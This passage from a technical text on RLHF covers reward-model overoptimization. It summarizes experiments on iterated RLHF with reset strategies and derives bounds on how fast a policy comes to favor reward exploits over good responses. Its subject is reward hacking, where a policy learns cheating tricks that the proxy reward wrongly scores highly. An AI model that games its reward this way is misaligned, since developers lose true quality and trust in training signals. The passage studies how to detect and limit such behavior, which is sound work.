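Developers often retrain the reward model on the latest policy's responses to try to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four iterations, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to simulate human judgments. In each iteration, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and they trained a 70-million-parameter proxy model on the labels.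 They then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

They compared three ways of starting each iteration:

- **From the supervised model.** Every iteration starts again from the base policy, which is also the reference.
- **From the last policy.** Every iteration continues from the previous result, which makes this a chained update with changing rewards.
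- **From an interpolation.** The starting parameters lie between the previous iteration's starting point and its result.

Starting from the supervised model was the most reliable option. In the first iteration, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, falling below zero. By the fourth iteration, policies that started from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at high divergences. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Most methods improved little after the third iteration, and all still showed some over-optimization.

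Continuing from the last policy gave the worst results. Policies trained this way over-optimized again in the second iteration and never recovered, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When preference data was combined in the same way, restarting from the supervised model improved the policy in every iteration. Interpolation improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover, and it did not match full restarts. Interpolation did better with a reward model of 160 million parameters.

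This is partly because a chain adds up all the rewards it has used, including the first reward model's mistakes, while a restart depends only on the newest reward.

But an exact chain could still recover. Suppose the developers run 20 rounds of the running example and then retrain the reward model so that it correctly scores C at −1. C is then 222 times as likely as B, and each corrected round at β = 1 divides that ratio by exp(2), or about 7.4, so B would overtake C after three rounds. If the developers had waited until round 40, recovery would still take only eight rounds under the exact formula. But by then B would appear about once in five million responses, so actual training would never sample it and could not learn to prefer it. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to a loss of entropy during prolonged optimization.

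Their experiments are a limited test of resets. The models were small, and the gold model only approximates human judgment. The β of 0.0001 was also too small to restrain the policy much, since it allowed divergences of 200 nats on responses of at most 256 tokens. As in the trait experiments of Roe and colleagues, restarting changes both the reference and the starting weights, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

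The third-round decline in the iterative DPO runs of Fu and Xue also came despite new labels in every round.

### What to consider in a particular case

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust the highest rewards, as the correlation of 0.97 in the running example shows. The type of reward matters more.

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and to only one kind of wrong answer. Responses with equal reward keep their relative odds. So if the base policy is correct 10% of the time and gives the rewarded wrong answer 0.1% of the time, even the greedy maximizer is wrong on only about 1% of its responses. If the two rates were swapped, it would be wrong about 99% of the time.

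Many resets are therefore fairly safe on problems that the base policy solves honestly much more often than it cheats, and dangerous on problems where cheating is the only realistic way to get the reward. Removing the dangerous problems from the training set may help more than stopping early. It also prevents the policy from learning a trick on impossible problems and then using it on ordinary ones, which can happen because all prompts share the same network.

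A reward model that scores the exploit above the good response is more dangerous, because every round then moves probability from the good response to the exploit.

**How common the exploit is under the base policy.** If the exploit's reward exceeds that of the good response by Δ, it overtakes the good response after

(β/Δ) × log(p_good/p_exploit) rounds,

where the probabilities are those of the base policy. For B and C this is 9.2 rounds. If C were a thousand times rarer, the number would rise to 23. Reducing the reward error from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise it to 18.4, nearly as much. In other words, halving the error gives almost the same protection as making the exploit a thousand times rarer.

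The acceptable number of rounds also depends on how much harm an exploit causes. If C were worth −100 instead of −1, the first round would lower the expected true value from −0.001 to −0.15, so no number of rounds would be acceptable with this reward.

The number of resets to allow depends partly on whether anyone retrains the reward model between rounds. Retraining works only if the exploit appears in the new data. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses. In the running example, if the base policy generated all of them, about two would be C, which is too few to correct the reward model reliably. If the policy after four rounds generated them, about 120 would be C.

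It therefore makes sense to run a few rounds, collect comparisons from the latest policy, and retrain the reward model before the policy comes to rely mainly on exploiting its errors. Wolf and colleagues' results favor returning to the base policy at that point and repeating the planned number of rounds with the new reward. This takes more training, but it removes the effect of the old reward's errors on the policy.

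**How much total drift is acceptable.** Total drift limits how common an exploit can become, whatever method produced the policy. If the exploit's probability rises from p_0 to p, the drift must be at least

p log(p/p_0) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p_0)).

This is the KL divergence when we record only whether each response is the exploit. Ignoring the other differences between responses can't increase the divergence. With a total drift of 2 nats, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million can reach at most 18%. One that starts at 0.1% can reach at most 39%, and one that starts at 10% can reach at most 95%.

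Limiting the size of each step doesn't bound the total drift, so limiting drift requires a penalty or measurement relative to the base policy. Even then, keeping drift small mainly protects against responses that the base policy would rarely give. The policy can still exploit the reward with fluent, natural text.

In the running example, stopping too early loses at most the 0.65 of true value that training could have added. Going too far can lose 1.74, because the policy ends up far worse than the base policy. Stopping early is also easy to correct by running another round, but a policy that has stopped producing good responses may not recover.

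Developers should save a checkpoint after each round and evaluate it with something other than the training reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. If these results get worse while the training reward rises, the best policy is probably an earlier checkpoint, and another reset would move the policy further from it.
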